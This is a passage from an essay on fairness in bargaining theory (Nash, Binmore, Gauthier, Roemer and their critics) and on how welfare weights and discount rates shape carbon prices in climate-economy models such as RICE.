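| Minimise the largest relative concession (Gauthier) | £61.80 | £61.80 |

Every share in the table is an equilibrium of the same game, so the values come in through the rule used to choose among them. The division that maximizes the sum of utilities depends on the scale used for Bob's utilities, for the same reason as in Harsanyi's theorem. The division that maximizes John Nash's product doesn't, because multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 makes every product ten times as large, and the same division still has the largest one. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require comparing Ann's welfare with Bob's, which also means it can't take into account that Bob might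 need the money more.

Nash proposed the rule in 1950 as an account of what two ideally rational bargainers would agree on. Strictly, it multiplies together the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement, which here is nothing. Ann gets more than half because she is bolder. At an equal split, she would accept about a 2% risk of ending up with nothing to get one more pound, while Bob would accept only about 1%. When she has £66.67 and he has £33.33, each would accept about a 1.5% risk, so neither is more willing than the other to hold out.

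This plausibly predicts what happens when people bargain hard, but it is a strange standard of fairness. If Bob fears risk because his rent is due, the Nash product gives him less for being poor.

Maximising the product also gives a larger share to someone who would get more without an agreement. Suppose Bob also values money in proportion to the amount, so that the rule would normally split it equally. If Ann would get £40 without an agreement and Bob would get nothing, her share rises to £70. If she would get the whole £100 without an agreement, the rule gives Bob nothing.

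### Binmore: fairness picks the equilibrium

Binmore starts from the fact that people usually deal with each other more than once. If the two fishing crews described earlier shared the lake for only one season, both would fish freely. But suppose each crew limits its catch until the other cheats, and fishes freely from then on. A crew that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later season, instead of 3 every season. If the chance of another season is always at least one in three, neither crew can expect to gain by cheating.

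Less equal arrangements can last too. One crew might fish freely every other season while the other always holds back, giving them averages of 3.5 and 1.5. The crew that does worse would average only 1 if the arrangement broke down, so it has a reason to accept 1.5. The general result is called the folk theorem because several game theorists found it independently in the early 1950s. If players are patient, expect to keep meeting and can monitor one another, they can sustain almost any pattern of play as an equilibrium, as long as each player averages more than the others could hold them down to.

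Binmore concludes that people can cooperate without an outside enforcer. Diamond traders in Antwerp hand each other stones to examine without written contracts, because traders shut out anyone they suspect of cheating. Among friends the punishment is usually milder, such as a gruffer greeting. Police and judges are also players in the game, since they have interests of their own.

The theorem leaves people with too many equilibria, and Binmore thinks that "fairness is our name for the device that evolution came up with" to choose one. He suggests that it began with early humans sharing food as insurance against hunger, as vampire bats do. A bat that goes several nights without blood dies, so bats that have fed share with hungry roostmates, who return the favour later. When two foragers agree in advance how to share food on days when only one of them finds any, neither knows who that will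 be, so each has a reason to care about the share of the one who finds nothing.

He thinks people later extended this habit to imagining themselves as somebody else. The result resembles what Rawls called the "original position", the device of choosing without knowing who you will be. Binmore says that it leads to Harsanyi's sum only if some outside power holds people to the deal. Without one, somebody who turns out to be a loser can demand to start again, and he argues that the parties will then settle on an egalitarian rule:

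Ann's gain ÷ Ann's index = Bob's gain ÷ Bob's index

In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) calls these numbers social indices. They express how much people in a culture think each person deserves in a given setting, and someone with twice the index gets twice the gain. Experiments by social psychologists support a rule of this form, with people calling a division fair if gains are proportional to worth. Binmore also notes that surviving hunter-gatherer societies on several continents had no bosses and shared meat very equally.

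The rule can't be applied until someone fills in the indices. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* quotes the economist Ehud Kalai, who studied proportional bargaining in the 1970s, as admitting that "a more difficult problem is to find what these proportions should be". Binmore answers that people pick up the indices by imitating those they admire, and that over time the indices shift until the egalitarian rule gives the same result as the Nash product. In the example, Ann's index would have to settle at about 11.5 times Bob's on the original scales. Ann and Bob might sincerely believe that they were dividing the money by desert, but they would reach the same division as they would have by hard bargaining.

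Binmore accepts this. He writes that standards for comparing people "will necessarily reflect the underlying power structure of a society". He offers his theory as a description of how fairness works and says he has no moral authority to tell anyone how to live, so it is hard to accuse him of hiding a value commitment. The accusation would fit a planner who used Binmore's egalitarian rule as a guide to what is right and forgot where the indices came from.

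In a comment published with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden also doubts the description. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, he says, the one who arrived first usually goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and it probably spread because it is easy to learn. They don't need to imagine a bargain behind a veil of ignorance, yet they still resent anyone who pushes in. Binmore replies that he too believes norms emerge gradually, but that Rawls and Harsanyi had noticed something real about how fairness works. Sugden's explanation is simpler, at least for traffic, but it is less helpful when people must divide something new and have no convention to follow.

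### Gauthier: a bargain that rational people keep

Gauthier wanted to show that morality is "a rational constraint" derived from "the non-moral premisses of rational choice" (quoted in Le Pargneux, 2025, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*). He distinguished a "straightforward maximiser", who cheats whenever it benefits him, from a "constrained maximiser", who keeps fair bargains with others who will do the same. Gauthier argued that people can often tell the two apart and will refuse to deal with straightforward maximisers, so a self-interested person does better by becoming a constrained maximiser.

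His original rule for a fair bargain is based on how much each side gives up. The best result for either person is to get the whole £100, which has a utility of 100 for Ann and 10 for Bob. If Ann gets £61.80, she gives up 38.2% of her best utility. Bob gets the other £38.20, which has a utility of 6.18 for him, so he also gives up 38.2%. Any other division would make one of them give up a larger share. Nash's rule gives Ann almost £5 more. Both men were asking what rational people would agree to, so rationality alone doesn't settle even this small question.

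Gauthier also holds that, roughly, nobody may improve their bargaining position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. If Ann's £40 fallback were money she had taken from Bob, Gauthier wouldn't count it. This restriction makes his bargain much more attractive, but it is hard to see why a purely self-interested Ann should accept it. It looks like a moral premise that Gauthier needed to reach a moral conclusion.

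Binmore and Gauthier disagree about whether people will keep a bargain that they could profitably break. Gauthier wrote, "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous." Binmore asks for evidence that people can bind themselves to keep such a bargain, and cites laboratory experiments in which nearly everyone ends up cheating after about ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. He prefers to explain cooperation by people's expectation that they will deal with each other again.

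### Roemer: changing what counts as an equilibrium

The economist John Roemer keeps people's interests the same but changes how they choose. In his "simple Kantian equilibrium", each person picks the action they would want everyone to take, instead of the best reply to what others are doing. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everybody to follow. Each fishing crew prefers both crews holding back to both fishing freely, so both hold back, even in a single season with no threat of punishment.

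The difference also appears when the crews can choose how long to fish. Suppose each crew's catch per hour is 12 minus the total hours the two crews fish. In the usual equilibrium, each crew fishes for 4 hours and catches 16. If each instead fishes for as long as it would want both to fish, each fishes for 3 hours and catches 18.

When people differ, it is no longer clear what "the same action" means. Roemer defines one equilibrium in which nobody would want everyone to change their effort by the same percentage, and another in which nobody would want everyone to change it by the same amount. Suppose the burden of fishing is half the square of the hours worked for a fitter crew, and the full square for an older crew. Under the percentage version, the fitter crew fishes for 3 hours and the older one for 1.5, and after subtracting the burden they end up with 18 and 9. Under the equal-amount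 version, they fish for about 2.5 and 1.9 hours, and end up with about 16 and 10.8. A modeller who picks one of these definitions therefore also decides how much the older crew gets.

Binmore has a general argument against choosing what would be best if everybody chose it. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma describe what each player would do if they knew the other's choice, so a player who would cooperate with a known cooperator isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. He calls attempts to get round this "magical reasoning". The argument works against anyone who thinks that Kant's principle follows from self-interest, but less well against Roemer, who uses his equilibrium to describe how people cooperate. Le Pargneux says experiments suggest that people sometimes ask "what if everybody did that?" when they make moral judgements.

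### Whether self-interest is enough

The economist Herbert Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, argues that Binmore was wrong to build on the folk theorem because, with several players, its equilibria lack dynamic stability, meaning that play may not return to them after a disturbance. A mistake can be such a disturbance. Suppose each crew on a lake mistakes bad luck for cheating in 5% of seasons, and then fishes without restraint from then on. Cooperation between two crews has about a 60% chance of lasting five seasons, but with ten crews the chance is only about 8%. Cooperation would survive more mistakes if punishments were milder, and Binmore says that people mostly use mild ones, but these also deter determined cheats less.

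In *The evolution of fairness norms*, the economist Paul Seabright (2006) argues that Binmore's theory faces a dilemma. If early humans watched each other closely enough to punish every cheat, they could also have bargained face to face, and anyone moved by fairness would have lost out to tougher bargainers. If they didn't watch each other that closely, a sense of fairness might have helped them coordinate, but selfish people would often have cheated without being seen. For example, a forager who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. Seabright thinks it unlikely that punishing cheats took less contact than bargaining, since a band could agree on its rules by meeting once in a while.

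He and Gintis think that people evolved to care about more than themselves and their relatives. Many of us return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves us worse off, a tendency they call strong reciprocity. Seabright argues that a few such people can change how everyone else behaves, because selfish people then gain by seeming trustworthy. In *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality*, Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008) add that people take pleasure in acting ethically and feel pain when they don't.

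Binmore (2006) replied to both critics by asking who cares whether the reciprocity behind human cooperation is "of the strong kind or the weak kind". Seabright had already explained why the difference matters in practice. If people cooperate only because they fear punishment, a government that wants more cooperation should watch them more closely or punish them more severely. But there is some evidence that heavier penalties for tax evasion can make honest taxpayers pay less, because they take the penalties as a sign that others are cheating.

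Jonathan Riley disputes Binmore's view that a utilitarian outcome needs an outside enforcer. Riley sees little evidence that human nature is fixed by selfish genes. If culture can shape it, people might come to regard certain vital interests as equally important whoever has them, and to punish themselves with guilt for violating them. A utilitarian outcome could then be an equilibrium without an outside enforcer. Guilt that lowered a fishing crew's payoff from cheating by 2 would have the same effect as the fine of 2 described earlier. Binmore's framework allows for this, since the payoffs in a game can include anything people care about. But this possibility weakens his case against Harsanyi, because what is stable depends partly on the values people have grown up with.

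### People with nothing to bargain with

One of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's objections to Gauthier is that nobody took part in Gauthier's bargain. It may be rational to keep a promise you made, but you would have made endless promises in imaginary situations, and Gauthier needs to explain why this one binds you. Carlsmith also thinks the theory gives the wrong reason for behaving well. If a man beats up somebody sleeping in an alley, his mistake on Gauthier's view is ultimately that he has failed to serve his own interests. Most people would say his mistake has to do with the person he hurt. This second objection resembles Anne's complaint about her husband John.

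His most serious objection is about power. He imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can give himself one happy day or give the other man two, so if they cooperate, each gets two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive, and Gauthier gives a selfish Big no reason to cooperate instead. Gauthier's restriction on bargaining positions doesn't protect Little, because it applies only between people who mean to cooperate. Animals, people not yet born and some severely disabled people are in Little's position, unless somebody with more power happens to care about them.

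Carlsmith has become more sympathetic to Gauthier. He thinks much of ordinary moral life depends on reputation and returned favours, and that philosophers tend to play this down. He suggests calling this part "cooperation" and keeping "morality" for something else. That seems sensible, because the theory can then explain why Ann and Bob keep their agreements without implying that Big does nothing wrong.

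Binmore would answer that ideals don't last unless they are equilibria. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, he asks what anyone would have gained by calling for the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle thought that some people were natural slaves. He says reformers should first work out which arrangements could sustain themselves, and only then ask which is best.

This is good advice for someone designing an institution, since a plan that depends on people acting against their own motives forever will probably fail. But it doesn't help anyone choose between arrangements that could all last. Slave societies survived for many centuries, partly because slaves, as Seabright points out, couldn't walk away from the social contract. Societies without slavery can last too, so someone who prefers them needs a reason other than stability. Binmore says his own preferences come from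 his upbringing. It is also hard to predict which ideals are hopeless, because people who argue for an ideal can change what others will accept.

Seabright makes a related point with the case of an African woman who refuses her mother's wish to circumcise her daughter. It is more plausible that she is arguing that her society's rules should be different, or that she and her daughter belong to a wider society, than that she has misunderstood the rules. A theory that identifies morality with the current equilibrium makes it hard to describe what she is doing.

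### What evolutionary models can explain

Several philosophers have simulated how norms of fairness might spread. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, describes a version of Brian Skyrms's work in which pairs of people divide a ten-slice cake, each demanding 3, 5 or 7 slices. People who do worse than average switch to demands that do better. From most starting points, everyone ends up demanding 5.

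Not every population settles on equal shares. If three-sevenths of people demand 3 and the rest demand 7, both groups average 3, and someone who demanded 5 would average only about 2.1. The population can stay like this indefinitely, although everyone would be better off with equal shares. Real societies also keep unequal norms, and *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* mentions evidence of lasting discrimination in how groups share resources. The rule that emerges also depends on the model. According to Volkov, some of Justin Bruner's models favour the Nash solution, while another, in which people first negotiate over which options to consider, favours the utilitarian one.

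Critics say that such models don't explain morality. A simulated person who demands half the cake because that has worked well in the past is being prudent, and has no sense that taking more would be wrong. One critic, J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built many of these models, concluded that they could show only why people act as if they were punishing wrongdoers, not why they really punish.

Volkov replies that the critics need to specify what is missing. He adopts the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as anger and guilt, and treats an emotion as something that a situation triggers and that makes certain actions more likely. His own model has 200 agents who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Some feel anger when cheated, which reduces their payoff further and may lead them to punish the cheat at a loss to themselves. Agents can change how they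 play and, less often, their type. Angry and unemotional cooperators coexisted under some settings, while under others the angry type survived even though some of its members cheated. The model can therefore represent having a moral emotion separately from behaving well, which the earlier models couldn't do.

He calls the model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger, and accepts that no simulation can show how an emotion feels. He also doesn't address whether the assumptions fit human prehistory. Still, he makes a reasonable case that evolutionary models could explain part of morality. Such an explanation would tell us why people get angry about unfair shares, but we would still have to decide whether their anger is justified.

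### Asking people to choose a compromise

If evolution had given people something like the Nash product, their judgements of fairness might reflect it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested it against the utilitarian sum. They asked American adults to imagine advising their local health department, which had three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals might shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or lower the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, a proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another would save each group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

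Participants chose which proposal was "the best compromise". In scenarios where the rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest were for the third option. Other participants saw bar charts in which the sum's choice covered the largest area, which might have nudged them towards the sum. Even so, 165 of 216 answers matched the product and only 26 the sum. The charts probably helped people understand the task, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, participants picked it in 97 of 132 answers with the area charts but only 56 of 132 without charts.

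The product also did better than the worst-off rule, and better than a sum with a penalty for inequality wherever the two disagreed. Bruner had earlier found that people preferred maximising the total to maximising the share of the worst off. Together, these results suggest that many people want a compromise between the total and the share of the worst off, which the product roughly provides.

The experiment gives less clear support to bargaining theory. Most of the reported figures come from scenarios in which every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. A product falls sharply when any group gets 1, so people may just have been unwilling to leave a group with almost nothing. Which proposal has the higher product also depends on the starting point. If we add 50 to every figure in the example, the product favours the unequal proposal, by 1,162,851 to 1,030,301, though the differences between the groups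 are unchanged. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something everyone could accept.

The choice of rule matters more often in some sets of cases than in others. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product gave different answers in about 17% of randomly generated scenarios, but in only about 1.5% (1,521 of 98,694) of a collection of everyday moral dilemmas.

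The study's participants also had no stake in the divisions they judged. The groups were equal in size and had the same fallback, and participants had no information about how any group felt about risk. Under those conditions the Nash product looks generous to whoever has least. The study didn't test whether people would still approve of it when it gives Bob £33.33 because he is afraid of going home with nothing.

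## Climate models: weights chosen so that the present distribution of income counts as best

Binmore expects the indices people use to compare one another to shift until a fair division gives the same result as hard bargaining. Some climate economists produce a similar match on purpose. Their models add up the welfare of the world's regions, with weights chosen so that the existing distribution of income scores highest.

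### What the models maximise

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later production. In each period the model can spend some output on abatement, meaning cuts in emissions, which leaves people less to consume now and more later. The computer searches for the path of abatement with the highest value of

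W = the sum, over all regions and years, of weight × population × discount factor × u(c)

Here c is consumption per person, and u(c) is utility, a number for how well off the average person in the region is. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The optimal carbon price is the price per tonne of carbon dioxide that would lead emitters to follow the best path.

The economist William Nordhaus built two of the best-known climate models. DICE treats the world as a single region, so it never compares rich and poor people living at the same time. RICE divides the world into twelve regions, so it has to make that comparison.

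### Weights that leave incomes alone

Suppose there are two regions with equal populations, one with an income of $50,000 per person and the other with $2,500, and that utility is the logarithm of income. An extra dollar then adds 1 ÷ income to a person's utility, so a dollar lost in the poor region counts 20 times as much as a dollar lost in the rich one. Negishi weights cancel this difference. The modeller sets each region's weight in inverse proportion to the value of an extra dollar there:

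| | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Utility lost with one dollar | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |
| Negishi weight | 20 | 1 |
| Weighted loss | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

With equal weights, moving money from rich to poor would raise the score until everybody had $26,250. With weights of 20 and 1, moving $1,000 from each rich person to each poor person lowers the score by about 0.07, and moving $1,000 the other way lowers it by about 0.11. No transfer from the present incomes raises the score. But this isn't evidence that those incomes are good, because the same procedure would have made other starting incomes score highest too. If the regions had started with $40,000 and $12,500, for example, the weights would have been 3.2 and 1.

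The weights take their name from the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that one can find the equilibrium of a competitive market by maximising a sum of utilities with weights of this kind. This is convenient for modellers, since computers are good at maximising. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how modellers apply the result. They run the model with no trade or transfers between regions, work out what an extra dollar is worth in each, set the weights accordingly and run the model again. The model's optimum is then the equilibrium of an imaginary market in which emitters pay for the damage they do and no region gives money to another.

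### Transfers that are not on offer

The economist Elizabeth Stanton argues that choosing these weights is an ethical decision that most users of the models know nothing about. The weights treat welfare as more valuable in richer regions, but published descriptions tend to use the phrase "equalizing the shadow price of capital". She thinks it extremely likely that many policymakers don't realise a recommended path is optimal only if rich countries' welfare takes priority and redistribution is impossible.

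She is surely right that the choice is ethical, but her evidence that modellers conceal it is mixed. She infers what users believe from how the models are written up, not from asking them. Some of the modellers she quotes were quite frank. Keller and colleagues wrote in 2003 that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve social welfare, but that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Alan Manne, who helped build another model, described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". A specialist could find these remarks, but a minister who sees only a recommended carbon price probably couldn't.

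Keller's remark also contains the modellers' main defence. Without the weights, the best policy in a model that adds up utilities is to equalise incomes across the world, which no government has offered to do. Nordhaus and Zili Yang found that RICE would even send capital to poor regions through its channel for sharing technology, making "redistributions under the pretext of technological transfers". A government that asks how fast to cut emissions could reasonably object to this answer. Stanton replies that foreign aid already redistributes income, and that the abatement in the models' best policies is also beyond the reach of present technology. But aid is tiny compared with equalising the world's incomes, so its existence only slightly weakens the modellers' defence.

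*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) offers a better reply by separating the weights a model gives to people's welfare from the policies it allows. A modeller who thinks transfers are impossible can forbid them and still give everyone's welfare the same weight. For example, a cut in emissions might cost each person in the rich region $100 and spare each person in the poor region $60 of damage. With equal weights, the welfare loss is 0.002 and the gain is 0.024, so the cut is well worth making. With Negishi weights, the cut fails because the $100 cost exceeds the $60 benefit. The rich region could make this cut without sending anyone a dollar, so the impossibility of transfers is no reason to reject it.

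Another defence is that the models are only descriptive. Nordhaus has written that if the distribution of income is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". This defence works for someone simulating a market, but it doesn't work for anyone who then uses the result to say what carbon price the world ought to have. The simulation also has a technical flaw, because RICE resets the weights in every period. Lang cites work by David Anthoff, Francis Dennig and Johannes Emmerling showing that this distorts how each region trades the present against the future, so the solution isn't even efficient.

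Modellers also like Negishi weights because they produce the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars. Suppose avoiding a tonne costs $30 in the poor region and $300 in the rich one. Making the cut in the poor region saves $270, but with logarithmic utility it does more harm, because losing $30 there reduces welfare as much as losing $600 in the rich region. The rich region could pay the poor one to make the cut, which would leave both better off, but the model was meant to exclude such transfers.

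### How far carbon prices move

Lang, an economist at ETH Zurich, tested how much the weights matter by running RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights, ruling out transfers both times. He also varied impatience, the rate at which the model marks down welfare merely because it comes later. Prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide:

| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one world price | Equal weights, regional prices |
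|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 price, impatience 1.5% | $25 | $29 | $5 to $338 |
| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |
| 2025 price, impatience 0.1% | $100 | $121 | $23 to over $638 |
| Peak warming | 1.84°C | 1.73°C | 1.59°C |

If the whole world must have one carbon price, replacing Negishi weights with equal weights raises it by about 15% at the higher rate of impatience and 21% at the lower. The weights therefore affect the recommendation, but reducing impatience has a much larger effect, multiplying the price by four. This suggests that Negishi weights are not the main reason why some models recommend slow action.

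The weights matter much more when carbon prices can differ between regions. At 1.5% impatience, the best price is $338 in the United States, $199 in the European Union, $32 in China, $10 in India and $5 in Africa. The poorest regions emit more than on the Negishi path, but rich regions cut so much more that global emissions over the model's full run are 21% lower. Rich regions consume less for a long time as a result, though every region gains after 2150.

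Most of the difference between the two world prices comes from Africa, whose Negishi weight in 2025 is about one-seventieth of the American one. Africa has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang left Africa out of the equally weighted total, the price fell almost exactly to the Negishi path. Peak warming also returned to 3.00°C when he gave Africa the same temperature damage as the United States. The result therefore depends heavily on damage estimates for one region, and Lang says the evidence on regional differences needs strengthening. He used a single model and did not account for uncertainty or for inequality within regions.

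Caring about inequality can lower the carbon price as well as raise it, because the cost of abatement also falls partly on poor people, and equal weights make that cost count for more. In one of Lang's simplified examples, the poor region suffers only half as much damage relative to its income as the rich region, and equal weights lower the price by 17%. The objection that Negishi weights protect polluters therefore depends on facts about who gets hurt.

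### Adding up dollars

A government can't avoid this argument by adding up everybody's gains and losses in money without weights, because that amounts to the same weighting, as Bressler and Heal (2022) show in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*. A person's Negishi weight is 1 divided by the utility they get from an extra dollar, so multiplying that utility by the weight makes an extra dollar count the same for everyone. An analyst who adds up unweighted dollars in the example has given the rich person's welfare 20 times the weight of the poor person's, probably without noticing.

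As one remedy, Stanton suggests that modellers could maximise income instead of utility. This would at least treat regions and generations consistently, but it would keep the regional weighting she objects to. Her other suggestions are better. Modellers could publish results with and without the weights, or use models that simulate a policy's effects without searching for an optimum.

The usual case for adding up dollars is the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed around 1940. A policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. Stanton quotes Sen's objection that such tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners pay, we can judge the outcome with the payments included, and if they don't, the losers have little reason to care that they could have. Defenders can answer that, within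 one country, taxes and later policies will roughly even out the gains and losses. Bressler and Heal point out that no authority taxes the whole world, and that nobody expects Americans to compensate people in Niger for deaths several decades from now. They compare emissions to dumping toxic waste in another country, though a country asked to take waste can refuse or demand payment, and it has no such choice about warming.

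The weighting is hard to ignore when economists put a value on deaths. They value a small risk of death by what people would pay to avoid it. If a rich person would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk and a poor person would pay $1, the method values the rich person's death at $1 million and the poor person's at $10,000. In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, valued a death in a rich country at ten times a death in a poor one. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the panel's negotiated summary implicitly rejected the valuation.

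The method is reasonable in some cases. Bressler and Heal imagine a charity that builds roads in the Congo and values each traffic death at the German figure, about 87 times the Congolese one. The charity would hardly ever build a road, even if the people who would bear the risk badly wanted one. In this case the same people get the benefit and run the risk, so their own trade-off deserves respect. That reasoning doesn't apply when Americans burn fuel and Congolese people bear the risk, because the Congolese aren't making a trade-off.

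US agencies have long valued every death equally while adding up other losses in unweighted dollars. Bressler and Heal show that, on standard assumptions, this is equivalent to applying inequality weights to deaths but not to other losses. They would apply the weights to every kind of loss. A planner who objects to counting a poor person's death for less than a rich person's, but accepts counting the loss of the poor person's farm at its market price, would have to explain the difference.

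Even the choice of currency conversion can determine whether a policy shows a net gain or a net loss. Suppose a policy gains Germany €1 million and costs the Congo €1.5 million, measured by what money buys in each country. The world seems to lose €500,000. At market exchange rates, the Congo's loss is only about €830,000, and the policy shows a net gain of €170,000. Climate economists usually use purchasing power, which is closer to what people can consume. But only the market figures show whether Germany could compensate the Congo, so analysts who use purchasing power have already given up the compensation test.

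### Weighing the future

The discount rate compares people living at different times. To derive it, we can ask how much a dollar in t years adds to the model's score compared with a dollar today. In the utility function that modellers most often use, an extra dollar adds c^(−η) to utility. The number η (eta) sets how quickly extra dollars lose value as people get richer, and therefore how averse the model is to inequality. An η of 1 gives the logarithm. If consumption grows at a rate g, an extra dollar in year t adds e^(−ηgt) times as much utility as one today. Impatience, d, then reduces the weight of that utility by a further e^(−dt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(d + ηg)t), so the discount rate is

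r = d + ηg

Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, used an impatience of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's figures at about the same time were roughly 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which give 5.5%. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate (1,000,000 ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰) and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

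Impatience accounts for less than half of the gap, although it is the easiest part to argue about. If Stern had used Nordhaus's rate of impatience and kept his own η and growth rate, the damage would have been worth about $63,000. If he had kept his own rate of impatience and used Nordhaus's η and growth rate, it would have been worth about $18,000.

Stern saw no reason to give people less weight because they are born later, and his rate of 0.1% a year allows only for the chance that humanity dies out first. At 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for less than a quarter of ours. Stanton adds that we can't use a person's impatience about her own life to decide how to weigh other people's lives against hers, which is Rawls's point about the dentist applied to generations.

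Nordhaus chose his figures so that the discount rate would match what investments earn. If $4,700 invested at 5.5% grows to $1 million in a century, then spending $50,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage seems to cheat our descendants, who would rather have the proceeds of investing the $50,000. This is a strong argument if somebody really makes that investment and keeps it for the people who suffer the damage. Otherwise, the argument applies the compensation test again, this time to losers who are not yet born.

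Raising η from 1 to 2 makes future damage matter less, because future people are richer in the model. By the same reasoning, it should make poor people alive today matter more, since a dollar in the poor region would count 400 times as much as a dollar in the rich one, instead of 20 times. Negishi weights cancel this second effect and leave the first. Stanton's best objection is that the models apply diminishing returns between generations, where this favours spending less on the climate, but not between regions.

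The consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose the rich region can pay today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years, and both regions grow at the same rate until then. The most that it should pay is:

| Where the damage falls | Stern's figures | Nordhaus's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rich region | $249,000 | $4,700 |
| Poor region, Negishi weights | $249,000 | $4,700 |
| Poor region, equal weights | $5.0 million | $1.9 million |

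With equal weights, the disagreement shrinks from a factor of more than 50 to less than 3, because the high η that makes Nordhaus discount the future heavily also puts a high value on benefits to the poor. At 2% growth, people in the poor region would have about $18,000 a year in a century, still far less than the $50,000 of the people paying today. The usual reason for discounting, that the beneficiaries will be richer than we are, therefore wouldn't apply. The effect would be smaller if the poor region caught up, and Lang likewise finds that faster growth in poor countries brings the two sets of weights closer together.

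### Conclusions that survive a change of weights

Sen's partial ranking also works when people disagree about welfare weights, if the analyst keeps only the comparisons that hold under every set of weights a reasonable person could defend. In the table above, a measure that protects the poor region for $4,000 passes under all four combinations, and one that costs $6 million fails under all four. At $1 million, the result depends on the regional weights, whichever discount rate we use. At $100,000, the measure fails only under Nordhaus's figures with Negishi weights.

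Lang's results allow a similar exercise with a whole model. He calculated the world carbon price that each region would choose if only its own welfare counted. At 1.5% impatience, Russia and Eurasia would choose $7 for 2025, China $13, India $29, the United States $30, the European Union $63 and Africa $64. A price of $7 should beat no price under any regional weights, since no region would choose less. This conclusion is weak, because Russia's preferred path leads to almost 4°C of warming. Between $7 and $64, raising the price helps some regions and hurts others, so whether to raise it depends on the weights chosen for them. Lower impatience should raise the whole range, because the benefits of abatement come late.

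Some stronger conclusions also hold under both Negishi and equal weights. In all of Lang's solutions, rich regions should have a carbon price of at least $25 now. But the claim that every country should have the same price, which economists often present as purely a matter of efficiency, holds only with Negishi weights or transfers.

Partial ordering still requires value judgements, because somebody has to decide which weights are defensible. The more weights an analyst admits, the fewer policies she can rank. If she had to include the view of a government that gives foreigners no weight, she could rank very few, and excluding that view takes a moral argument. A treasury also needs a single number to set a tax, so a range from $7 to $64 isn't enough. But it can choose a number within the range and explain whose interests led to that choice, which people can't learn from a single optimal price.

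### The official values

Governments mostly use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over time, expressed as a sum of money today. It isn't a carbon tax, though the two are easy to confuse.

Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, now publishes two values for the climate damage from a tonne of emissions. Its *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) recommends €990 for emissions in 2025 if the welfare of all generations counts equally, and €345 if later welfare is discounted by 1% a year. It also recommends that analysts who use one value test their result with the other. The agency's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) gives €1,000 and €350 for emissions in 2026. Both values use equity weights, which, unlike Negishi weights, count a dollar of damage more heavily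 where people are poorer.

An equity-weighted figure also depends on which region's dollars it is measured in. With logarithmic utility, a $1 loss to someone in the poor region is equivalent to a $20 loss to someone in the rich region, so it counts as $20 in rich-region dollars and $1 in poor-region dollars. Both figures are valid as long as the analyst states the cost of cutting emissions in the same unit.

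Canada's carbon value is C$271 for 2025 and C$275 for 2026, in 2021 dollars. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Social cost of greenhouse gas emissions* bases these values on a near-term discount rate of about 2%. This is the full rate r, so it isn't comparable with Germany's 0% and 1%, which reflect impatience alone. The values took effect in December 2022, and IISD (2026), a Canadian think tank, was still using the federal estimate in June 2026. Analysts can test their results at 1.5% and 2.5%. They can also find the lowest carbon value at which a regulation's benefits would cover its costs, then judge whether that value is plausible. This is sensible when the answer doesn't depend on the exact figure. But the standard tests in both countries vary only the treatment of time and leave the treatment of rich and poor regions fixed.

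Canada took its estimates from a draft by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the United States has since abandoned its own estimates. American agencies had used such values since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that set them. That May, the White House revoked the previous administration's figure of $190 per ton (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Clark (2025), the official who signed the order, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Under the guidance, agencies that are legally required to consider emissions should normally count only effects inside the United States.

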